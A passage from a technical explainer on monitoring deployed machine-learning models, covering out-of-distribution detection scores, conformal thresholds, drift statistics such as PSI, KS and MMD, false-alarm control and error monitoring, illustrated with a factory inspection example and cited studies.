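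The aluminium part is a realistic case. In a public collection of runway images for aircraft landing, Dario and colleagues found that 36% of the 12,212 training images fell outside the conditions they had defined for the system. They removed those images before training.

Unfamiliar inputs also don't always cause failures. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the cart's movements were very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed well within its safe limits. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is irrelevant to the task, but a general-purpose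 detector may well flag it.

Each question needs different evidence. A simple rule can compare the product code or belt speed with the approved list, without using the image. Software can estimate how similar an image is to the training data from the image alone. To predict errors, software usually examines how the model processed the image, such as its raw scores or the values in its inner layers.

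Dario and colleagues argue that any method based on the model's internal values or outputs belongs to the last question, because an unusual value can come from an unusual image or from a model error on an ordinary one. Most methods presented as OOD detection use these values or outputs. By this argument, engineers should judge them by how many wrong predictions they catch rather than by how well they recognise unfamiliar images.

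### Four common scores

A detector scores how unusual each input is and flags the input when the score is too high. The formulas below compute this score for an image x, where fₖ(x) is the model's raw output for label k.

The simplest score uses the confidence the model already reports:

1 − (largest softmax value for x).

The softmax score is known to fail in cases like the cracked part, which the model classifies with a confidence of 0.98. The part scores only 0.02, so it looks ordinary. The score is still a respectable baseline. Hodge and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of several scores in which it did best overall, though no score was best for every dataset and model.

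The energy score keeps information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T), with T usually set to 1.

Raw scores of 5 for scratch and 0 for the other three labels give an energy of −5.0. Scores of −5 for scratch and −10 for the others give +5.0, although softmax gives both images the same confidence. The energy score can therefore flag an image whose raw scores are all low. It fails when an unfamiliar image produces a high raw score for some label, because one high score is enough to make the energy low.

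A third method measures the distance to the training images in the model's own features. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that an inner layer computes for image x, μ_c the average of those lists for training images with label c, and C their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. The score, called the Mahalanobis distance (here squared), is

D(x) = the smallest value, over all labels c, of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

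If the features are uncorrelated, this divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. A difference of 2 adds 1 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 2, but 16 if it is 0.5.

This method is good at recognising inputs completely unlike the training data, but much worse at recognising those that differ only slightly. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested it and the energy score on medical models in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, setting each threshold to flag 5% of familiar inputs.

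| Unfamiliar inputs | Model's accuracy on them | Flagged by energy | Flagged by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin model: photographs of faces | No correct label exists | 0% | 100% |
| Skin model: animals and vehicles | No correct label exists | 5% | 99.8% |
| Skin model: skin lesions from another collection | 74%, down from 92% | 14% | 10% |
| Lung model: sounds from online videos | No correct label exists | 8% | 98% |
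| Lung model: lungs recorded for another dataset | 2%, down from 79% | 7% | 46% |

The last row is the most worrying, because the lung model was wrong about nearly every recording and the better detector flagged fewer than half of them. On the inspection line, the equivalent might be familiar parts photographed by a new camera. The energy method may perform better than these results suggest, because Park and colleagues used existing models without additional training, and the method's developers report much better detection with it.

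The fourth score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th nearest training image, with k chosen by engineers. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it does not assume that the images of each label form a single bell-shaped cloud. But the software has to search the stored training images for every new part, and Hodge and colleagues warn that distance methods often scale poorly to large or high-dimensional data. The training set must also be clean. If it includes one photograph of a crack mislabeled "scratch" and k is 1, later cracks that resemble it will get low scores, which mark them as familiar.

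Mislabelled training images affect other detectors too. Hodge and colleagues describe a study of 20 detection methods in which detection was worse overall on models trained with unreliable labels. Many of the methods could not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

### Setting the threshold

These scores have no natural scale, so an energy of −5 tells an operator nothing by itself. A conformal p-value turns any of them into a rank. Engineers first score n ordinary parts that they kept out of training. For each new part, the software then computes

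p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

The software flags a part if its p-value is no higher than the chosen false alarm rate, say 1%. With 99 calibration parts, two of which score at least as high as the new part, the p-value is 3/100 and the software doesn't flag the part. Only a part that scores higher than all 99 gets a p-value of 1/100 and is flagged. With 98 calibration parts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/99, slightly more than 1%, so the software could never raise a flag.

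The guarantee comes from the counting argument used for prediction sets. An ordinary part that is exchangeable with the 99 others has at most a one in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them. Lin and colleagues cite several detectors for vehicles and other machines that use conformal prediction to control false alarms.

The calibration parts don't need to be labelled as scratches or dents, because these scores don't use the true label. Someone has to confirm that the parts are all ordinary production, since a few that aren't would raise the threshold. The parts also need to come from outside the training set. Every training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, so a nearest-neighbour threshold set on training images could flag almost everything.

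The 1% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, as coverage is. With 99 calibration parts, about one plant in seven would have an actual false alarm rate above 2%, or more than 40 false alarms in a shift of 2,000 parts. With 999, the software flags a part when at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as that part's score, and fewer than one plant in 100 would exceed 2%. If the lamp dims overnight, the scores of ordinary parts may rise, and the software could flag far more than 1% of them.

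The argument does not limit how many unfamiliar parts the detector misses. A detector that scored parts at random would still have a 1% false alarm rate, but it would flag only 1% of the cracked parts. The p-value is not the probability that a part is familiar, because that probability also depends on how rare unfamiliar parts are.

To estimate the miss rate, the plant has to deliberately run unfamiliar parts past the camera, such as parts from other products, cracked parts and parts with the wrong coating. Hodge and colleagues point out that measured performance depends heavily on which examples the testers choose, and that inputs close to the training data are the hardest to detect. A detector that catches every part from another product may therefore still miss most of the cracked ones.

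### Three monitors for aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on the same task, which was to find the runway in an image taken during landing. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough.

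The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits for the approved approach, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and flagged extreme values. The third recorded the ranges of the detector's last-layer values during correct detections and flagged values outside them. All figures below are shares of the 2,212 images.

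| Monitor | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Approved conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Likeness to the training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model's behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. The detector was wrong on about 20% of images, so flags raised at random would have been right about 20% of the time. Flags for images outside the approved conditions were right 22% of the time and flags for unfamiliar images 21%, so neither property predicted this detector's errors much better than chance. Flags from the monitor of the model's behaviour were right 38% of the time.

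The results changed when the researchers degraded the images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. These changes did not affect the position data, so only the second and third monitors could respond. With the weakest noise, the likeness monitor flagged almost every image, which caught all the errors but also rejected the 68% of images that the detector had handled correctly. With medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because that blur barely changed the four measurements the monitor uses.

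The monitor of the model's behaviour performed poorly on degraded images. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the model, so whatever disrupts the model can disrupt the monitor too. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first, then using the third monitor for finer distinctions.

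They accept a high rejection rate for badly degraded images, which should be rare in practice, but conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical use. A factory can tolerate more interruptions than an aircraft on final approach, but rejecting 41% of parts would send the operator about 100 an hour, and one person can review only 60.

### What should follow a flag

The review by Hodge and colleagues describes several responses to an alert. The system can prompt an operator to intervene, or it can switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance. If the operating environment has changed for good, engineers may need to retrain both the model and the detector. They must then revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues advise deciding before deployment what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess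 it and how to fix its cause.

The reason for a flag affects how the operator should respond. Hodge and colleagues contrast a blurred road sign with a type of sign the model has never seen, and a vehicle may need to handle the two differently. On the inspection line, a second photograph might fix a blurred image but would not help with a crack. For a crack, the operator has to set the part aside, and the model owner may have to add a new label.

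They also stress that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. The system may handle it well, but the safety case gives no assurance that it will. So even if the model labels the aluminium parts correctly for a week, the operator should not start accepting them until the plant has tested and approved the model for aluminium.

Hodge and colleagues think that in safety-critical uses, missing few unfamiliar inputs matters more than a good overall detection score. But they warn that too many false alarms would slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

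Some systems send flagged cases straight to a person. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) proposes this because people can often adapt to situations that are rare in the historical data. It cites research in which people outperformed an algorithm at pricing quotes with unusual features. Whether this works elsewhere depends on how well people handle unfamiliar cases.

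### How people handle unfamiliar cases

The largest study here, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), found only a small advantage for people, and in only one of its three tasks. Liu, Lai and Tan recruited 1,296 people for each task. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and to identify someone's profession from a short biography.

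The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving younger defendants and shorter biographies out of the training data. They trained the models for defendants only on people aged at least 25 or 26, and the model for biographies only on texts of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

| Accuracy without help from the other | Release terms | Reoffending | Professions |
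|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases: people | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| Familiar cases: AI | 68.4% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| Unfamiliar cases: people | 55.9% | 54.5% | 68.4% |
| Unfamiliar cases: AI | 55.0% | 56.1% | 76.6% |

The AI lost its large lead over people on the unfamiliar defendants, but people also did worse on them. Handing every unfamiliar case to an unaided person would have raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in the first task and lowered it by about 2 and 8 points in the other two. A flag therefore justifies a review only if the plant also knows that its operators do better than the model on flagged parts.

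On unfamiliar cases, people with AI assistance were never significantly more accurate than the AI alone, although they came closer to its accuracy than on familiar cases. They agreed with its wrong predictions less often for unfamiliar defendants than for familiar ones. When predicting professions, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar biographies, where it was less accurate. The participants were online workers, not judges, and saw predictions and explanations but no flag for unfamiliar cases.

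A smaller body of evidence suggests that people rely on AI more when it is less reliable. Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!*. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that people in that study relied on the model more when the data were unlike its training data, even though it performed worse there. Together with the mixed results of Liu and colleagues, this suggests that a plant can't count on operators to notice unfamiliar parts and become more cautious without a flag.

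The best way to combine human and AI judgements may also change from one topic to another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a weighted combination of the two on some topics and tested it on a topic left out of the fitting. Accuracy fell little or not at all on some topics and rose on questions about closing prices, but the effect was hard to predict. Weights fitted to judgements about steel parts may therefore work poorly for the plant's next product.

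People can instead decide in advance where to trust a model. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for a system that detects toxic comments, so that it would act only on comments containing those words. The rules made its reports more precise, whether the model was trained on similar comments or on different data. The combination beat both the model alone and the rules alone when the training comments were similar, but with a model trained on different data it did worse than keyword rules without any model.

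Park and colleagues tested how people respond to a familiarity score. They converted their detectors' output to a scale from 0 to 100, on which about 95% of familiar inputs score at least 90. In an online study, 192 members of the public saw 24 invented results from the skin, lung and Parkinson's disease models, half with the score and half without. High scores raised trust somewhat more than low scores reduced it. The scores had a smaller effect on people's willingness to make a medical decision.

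The cases were hypothetical and had no consequences, and the study measured trust and willingness to act rather than accuracy. Participants could also see or hear the inputs, so someone who noticed that a skin-cancer app had analysed an ordinary face might have distrusted the result even without a score. Park and colleagues acknowledge that assigning scores at random would have better isolated the scores' effect.

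The researchers also chose a poor label for the number on the screen, calling it a "confidence score" although it measures how familiar the input is, not how likely the answer is to be right. With the distance detector from the table, about 54% of the unfamiliar lung recordings would have scored 90 or more, while the model was right about only 2% of all the unfamiliar recordings. A patient who read 95 as a 95% chance of a correct diagnosis would be badly misled. An operator's screen should therefore show familiarity and confidence separately, with a message such as "This image is unlike the training images" for the flag and a figure for confidence.

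## Drift reports and their false alarms

Software might produce a drift report on the invented line by taking 14 measurements of each image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and comparing the distribution of each measurement with its distribution in the reference batch. The model owner then has to decide whether a difference is more than chance.

### What a batch report contains

The standard report from Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, is a typical example. It has a row for each feature, with the drifting ones first, and a row for the model's predictions. The predictions row can show a jump in the share of parts that the model labels "scratch", even without any true labels. The report also gives the share of features that have drifted, and by default it flags the whole data set as drifted only if that share is at least half.

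The default rule for detecting drift in a numerical or categorical feature depends on the number of reference cases. With up to 1,000, the software runs a significance test and reports drift if the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) is 0.05 or less. With more than 1,000, it computes a distance between the two batches and reports drift if the distance is at least 0.1. Unlike the significance test, this second rule does not adjust to the amount of data.

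These tests ignore empty values. If a sensor failed and left half its readings blank, the other half could look normal and the report would show no drift. Evidently AI therefore recommends a separate check on the share of missing values.

### A population stability index by hand

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether current borrowers resemble those in the data behind a credit model. It sorts the values of a feature into bins. If qⱼ is the share of the reference in bin j and pⱼ is the share of the new batch, then

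PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

Suppose engineers choose four brightness bins that each hold a quarter of the reference images. The lamp then ages, and a new batch is darker:

| Brightness | Reference (q) | New batch (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Dark | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Bright | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
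| Brightest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |

The products add up to a PSI of 0.228. None of them can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

Whether a PSI of 0.228 is high depends on the rule of thumb. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual one to a 1994 work by Lewis. Under that rule, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2, so the same batch would count as a "significant change". Neither rule accounts for the number of parts or bins.

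### Three other statistics

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the brightness example, the cumulative shares are 25%, 50% and 75% for the reference and 40%, 70% and 90% for the new batch. The largest gap is 20 percentage points, so the KS statistic is 0.20. Software normally uses the individual values instead of bins. When the reference is large, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of parts in the new batch. This threshold is 0.19 for 50 parts and 0.03 for 2,000.

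PSI and KS usually examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features go together. Suppose bright images used to have high contrast, and now the dark ones do. Brightness and contrast could each have the same distribution as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

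MMD² = average similarity of two new images + average similarity of two reference images − 2 × average similarity of a new image and a reference image.

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and MMD is close to zero. To get a p-value, the software mixes the two batches, splits the mixture at random many times, and counts how often the MMD between the two parts is at least as large as the original. According to DataEval, the computing time grows with the square of the number of images, and engineers have to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used a faster approximation on 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol. It detected 80.4% of strong artificial shifts and had a false alarm rate of 3.2%, using a threshold set on data without drift.

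Engineers can also train a classifier to tell reference images from new ones and test it on images left out of training. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier gives a random new image a higher "new" score than a random reference image. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With few images, a classifier can score above 0.5 by luck. For small sets of text data, Evidently AI compares the classifier's score with those of 1,000 random classifiers and reports drift only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the random scores.

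### Why small batches set off alarms

Even if nothing has changed, a batch of 50 parts will rarely have exactly five in each of ten equal bins. PSI counts this random unevenness as drift. A line that makes 2,000 parts a shift can still have batches this small if the model owner wants a separate report for each product or camera.

A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Write Δⱼ for pⱼ − qⱼ. When Δⱼ is small, ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) is roughly Δⱼ/qⱼ, so

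PSI ≈ Σⱼ Δⱼ²/qⱼ.

In random batches of n parts from an unchanged distribution, Δⱼ² averages qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)/n. Dividing by qⱼ leaves (1 − qⱼ)/n, and summing over B bins gives (B − 1)/n. With ten bins and 50 parts, the average PSI is 9/50 = 0.18, just below the limit of 0.2.

Multiplying the approximate PSI by n gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the standard measure of the gap between observed and expected counts. As Potgieter and colleagues explain, n × PSI therefore approaches a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom as batches grow, provided the reference shares are fixed. The chance of a false alarm with ten bins is the chance that a chi-squared variable with 9 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.2n:

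| Parts in the batch | Average PSI with no change | Chance that PSI exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.045 | Below 0.001% |

The approximation understates the false-alarm rate for small batches. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million batches of each size from an unchanged distribution with ten equal bins. PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of batches of 50 and 0.9% of batches of 100, compared with the approximation's 18.7% and 0.3%.

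They also simulated a moderate real shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. The estimate reached 0.25 in 54.6% of batches of 50 but only 0.03% of batches of 500, because it settled near 0.1 with more data. A fixed limit such as 0.25 can therefore trigger alarms mainly from noise in small batches and miss a real change in large ones.

A small reference batch also adds noise. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives limits that account for the sizes of both the reference and the batch being checked. For ten bins and a 5% false alarm rate, the limit is 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m), where n is the size of the batch being checked and m is the size of the reference. That is 0.34 for two batches of 100 and 0.034 for two batches of 1,000. With five bins and two batches of equal size, treating the reference as exact would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to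 about 31%.

Empty bins cause a different problem because they make the logarithm in the PSI undefined. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports that only 4 of 1,800 simulated comparisons produced a PSI when software chose the bins. Ba's approximation needs an expected count of at least five in every bin, so a bin holding 1% of the reference data would need a batch of at least 500. For data with small categories, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite when a bin is empty.

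### Real changes that are too small to matter

For 2,000 parts and a large reference, Ba's 5% limit falls to 0.0085. A PSI above that is good evidence of a change, but the change may be trivial. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000. The KS test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%, but the PSI is only 0.0001.

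Potgieter and colleagues instead start from the largest shift in any category that the owner will tolerate. They recommend rebuilding the model only when the data differ by more than a tolerable shift would plausibly produce. However, the tolerance they suggest shrinks in percentage terms as the batch grows. It is about 2 cases per category (4 percentage points) for 50 cases in five categories, but 15 cases (0.15 points) for 10,000 cases in 20 categories. A plant would do better to set a fixed tolerance in percentage points, based on what it knows about the process.

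One of DataEval's tests handles the problem more crudely, by treating any batch of more than 75 images as if it had 75. The average score then has to move by about 0.2 standard deviations to raise an alarm.

### Many features, many days

If the software tests 14 independent features at the 5% level every day, the chance of no false alarms on a day without drift is 0.95¹⁴ = 0.49. At least one therefore occurs on 51% of such days, or about 15 days in a 30-day month without drift. If features are correlated, as brightness and contrast often are, their false alarms tend to fall on the same days, but they still average 0.7 a day. Even a single test, run once a week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

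The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 14 features, a feature is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.0036. This keeps false alarms to at most 5% of days without drift, but a real change has to be larger for the test to detect it.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/14, the second with 2 × 0.05/14, and so on, then flags every feature up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.006 and 0.010 and the rest are above 0.05, it flags three features, while Bonferroni flags one. DataEval recommends Bonferroni when any single drifting feature would require action, and a procedure that limits the share of false alarms when the aim is to identify which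 features drifted.

By default, Evidently AI reports drift in the whole data set only if at least half of the features drift, which almost eliminates false alarms. With 14 independent features each tested at the 5% level, a false alarm would occur on about two in every million days without real drift. But a failing lamp that changed only brightness and contrast would not trigger an alarm.

A plant can also set its limit by simulation. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw many batches of the right size from the reference distribution, compute the statistic for each, and use the 95th percentile as the limit. To cover all 14 features at once, the plant could draw whole images and record the largest of the 14 PSI values in each batch. If there are enough real batches from past quiet shifts, they would be better than random draws. Parts from one shift share a lamp and a delivery of material, so quiet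 shifts differ from one another more than random batches do.

### Thirty quiet days

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms on Adult Income, a public data set with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, the software drew a random batch from the reference data, so any alarm was false. PSI used ten bins and an alarm limit of 0.2. The table compares the average of five repetitions with the chi-squared approximation, assuming that the features are independent and that an alarm occurs whenever any feature exceeds the limit.

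| Batch size | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Days predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

For a single feature, the approximation predicts only half a day of alarms in 30 days at a batch size of 100, so the number of features explains part of the excess, but not most of it. To produce alarms on 29 of 30 days, each of 14 independent features would have to exceed the limit about 22% of the time, instead of the predicted 1.8%. The approximation's error in the simulations with equal bins is much too small to account for that difference.

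Sparse bins are a more likely cause. Most people in Adult Income have no capital gains, for example, and most come from one country, so neither feature divides into ten equal bins. Suppose a bin holds 2% of the reference data. A batch of 100 records has a 13% chance of containing none from that bin. If the software then replaces the zero with 0.0001 to avoid an undefined logarithm, the bin adds 0.105 to the PSI, and two such bins push the PSI over the limit. One or two badly binned features could set off an alarm nearly every day. Singh attributes the alarms more generally to sampling noise in the bins.

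The KS test raised false alarms on at most 0.4 of the 30 days at any batch size. With batches of 200, it detected a 20-year shift in age on 90% of the days with drift, compared with 84% for PSI and none for MMD under its default settings. Singh recommends KS as the default for tabular data. But its false-alarm rate is suspiciously low, because 14 independent tests a day at the 5% level should have produced false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days.

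The paper reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its appendix tables list identical counts with and without the correction, for every batch size and all three methods Singh applied it to. The software may already have been correcting the "standard" version, which would also help explain the low KS counts. Two of the three methods, MMD and a similar one called LSDD, test all features together and so don't need a correction for 14 features. The paper also gives 0.05/14 as about 0.007, when it is about 0.0036.

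### Tests that allow daily checking

Correcting for 14 features does not account for testing them again every day. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a single sample will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if engineers keep repeating it. Some sequential tests avoid this by treating monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

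Take the darkest brightness bin, which holds 25% of the reference images. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money. It multiplies the money by 1.6 for each new image in the darkest bin and by 0.8 for every other image. If the share is still 25%, the average multiplier is

0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1,

so the bets make no profit on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1/20, no matter how often anyone looks. An alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. If the share rises to 40%, the money grows by about 5.6% per image and typically reaches 20 after 55 images or so.

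A running total of this kind is called an e-process. It tends to shrink while nothing changes, so a change after several quiet weeks could take a long time to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to start a new bet of one unit at every step and add up the results. The guarantee then applies to the average time until a false alarm, instead of the chance of ever having one.

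The simple bet also assumes that the images are independent and that the 25% is exact, but the plant estimates the 25% from a reference sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) presents a test for repeated comparisons with the same fixed sample. Runs of dark images from one delivery of material could still cause false alarms, because those images are not independent.

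Repeating a conventional test as data arrive can raise many more false alarms than using an e-process. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored language-model evaluations on two data sets. A conventional test repeated after every observation raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams without drift, while the e-process stayed within its false-alarm limit. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), a KS test recomputed every ten steps gave a false alarm in 32% of runs, compared with 3% for an e-process.

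The betting test in *What Changed?* (2026) raised no false alarms in its trials but took 20% longer to detect real drift. Its false-alarm guarantee ends at the first alarm, when the test restarts with a new reference and a new 5% allowance. To limit false alarms over the whole life of the model, a plant would have to divide the 5% among the restarts.

### What the model owner needs besides a score

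A PSI of 0.228 gives the model owner little to act on. A more useful entry for the same change might read: "Camera B's images have been darker since Monday's night shift. Only 10% fall in the brightest quarter of the reference range. Camera A is unchanged."

The bin calculations contain some of this detail. In the brightness example, the loss of very bright images accounts for 60% of the PSI. Ba proposes a similar breakdown for a related test and suggests listing any category that contributes more than twice an equal share. With four bins, that means more than 50%, so only the brightest bin would be listed. Ba also uses the sign of each contribution to determine the direction of the change, but no contribution can be negative when the test compares two samples. The report therefore needs to show the old and new percentages.

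An alarm usually comes later than the change. Farran's monitor, which tracks the calibration of predictions, estimates the two dates separately. DataEval can split a long record into windows and flag those that differ from the reference. Knowing when the change began, the shift engineer can check whether someone replaced a lamp or opened a new delivery of material that night.

The report should also cover what the change affected, such as which cameras and products, how many parts, and whether the model's predictions shifted. DataRobot, another monitoring product, plots the drift of each feature against its importance to the model, so that the owner can look first at large changes in important features. An average prediction is not enough, because shifts in two features can offset each other and leave it unchanged, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. Whether the model now makes more errors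 has to be checked separately.

The owner needs to see the batch size and the number of features tested next to every score. With ten bins, an unchanged feature has an average PSI of about 0.18 in a batch of 50, but the same score in a batch of 2,000 is overwhelming evidence of a change.

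## When a change in the data costs accuracy or coverage

A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error above a limit the plant has agreed on. A drift report can show that the images have changed, but not whether the shift is harmful. The most direct way to find out is to label a random sample of recent parts. When labels are scarce, it matters whether the change affects the inputs or the relation between inputs and labels.

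### Changes that no label-free monitor can detect

In the earlier example of concept shift, a customer tightened the specification so that hairline marks counted as scratches. Suppose that before the change the model was right on 1,940 of 2,000 parts (97%), including 100 parts with hairline marks, which it labelled good. If the next work shift produces the same mix of parts, the model is right on only 1,840 of them (92%), but the confidence scores, prediction sets, OOD flags and drift statistics stay the same.

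A label-free measure cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) if P(X) stays the same. Software computes the measure from the inputs and the model's outputs, and a fixed model's outputs depend only on the inputs, so the measure keeps its old distribution. The monitor then raises alarms at its usual false alarm rate, however many errors the model makes.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this case on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. A model trained on loans from 2008 predicted defaults in each of the next ten years. Four label-free measures tracked its scores, its confidence, the spread of its probabilities and the borrowers' features. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcome of some loans, from 3% in the first year to 25% from the fifth year on. The flips did not change any of the four measures in any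 year. This was certain in advance because flipping outcomes does not change the model's inputs, so the result checks the software and illustrates the argument but adds no independent evidence.

The same data also show the opposite problem. All four measures exceeded their limits every year from 2012 on, even without any artificial change, because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. The combined alarm was already at its maximum, so it could not rise when Solozobov added noise to the features.

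Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal some changes in P(Y | X). But if all the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs. It could reveal such a change only if one of the models had been trained on recent labels.

### Hidden pilots in a radio network

Monitoring works much better when some of the true answers arrive with the data, as they do in radio networks. A base station has to estimate how distance, buildings and movement have altered a phone's signal, so the phone intersperses its data with pilots, which are symbols the base station already knows. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) used pilots to monitor a neural network that makes this estimate.

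Each time slot contains 24 groups of pilots. The monitor hides six of them, has the network make its estimate from the other 18, and compares the estimate with what the base station measured at the hidden six. Those measurements contain random noise, but the noise is independent of an estimate made without them. On average, therefore,

squared difference = squared error of the estimate + variance of the noise.

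The base station measures the noise on frequencies that carry no signal and subtracts the noise variance, which leaves the network's error. The hidden pilots in effect serve as noisy labels, although the paper calls the method label-free because nobody knows the true state of the radio channel.

The network and a conventional method must be scored on pilots that were hidden from both when they made their estimates. When they were scored on the same pilots used to make the estimates, the conventional method looked better in 129 of 130 simulated conditions, but the network was actually better in 40 of the 130.

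They also compared the error monitor with two drift monitors, one tracking changes in the network's inner layers (activation drift) and the other tracking changes in its inputs. They set all three to a 5% false alarm rate on one reference channel. In the table, a window of 20 slots counts as harmful if the network's squared error is at least 1.5 times its level on the reference channel, and harmless if it is at most 1.2 times that level.

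| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in harmless windows |
|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% |

If one window in ten were harmful, about 50% of the error monitor's alarms would be for harmful windows, compared with 16% for activation drift and 12% for input drift.

The drift monitors reacted to unfamiliar channels whether or not the network handled them well. On one type of channel absent from training, the network's error stayed within 9% of normal, but the activation monitor raised an alarm in 59% of windows. Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor to 96% and 8%. But it raised the drift monitors' alarm rates on harmless windows to 60% and 53%, because more data make a real but harmless change easier to detect.

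Darabi and colleagues detect lasting rises in error with a running total called a CUSUM. For each window, they add the amount by which the error exceeds the normal level plus a margin, or subtract the shortfall, without letting the total fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. With 100 calibration windows, limits based on the variance of the error met the false-alarm target in 113 of 135 test settings. The failures came from occasional very large errors, which the variance did not capture well. Limits that accounted for these errors met the target in 128 settings, and in all 135 when there were 200 calibration windows, but they slowed detection.

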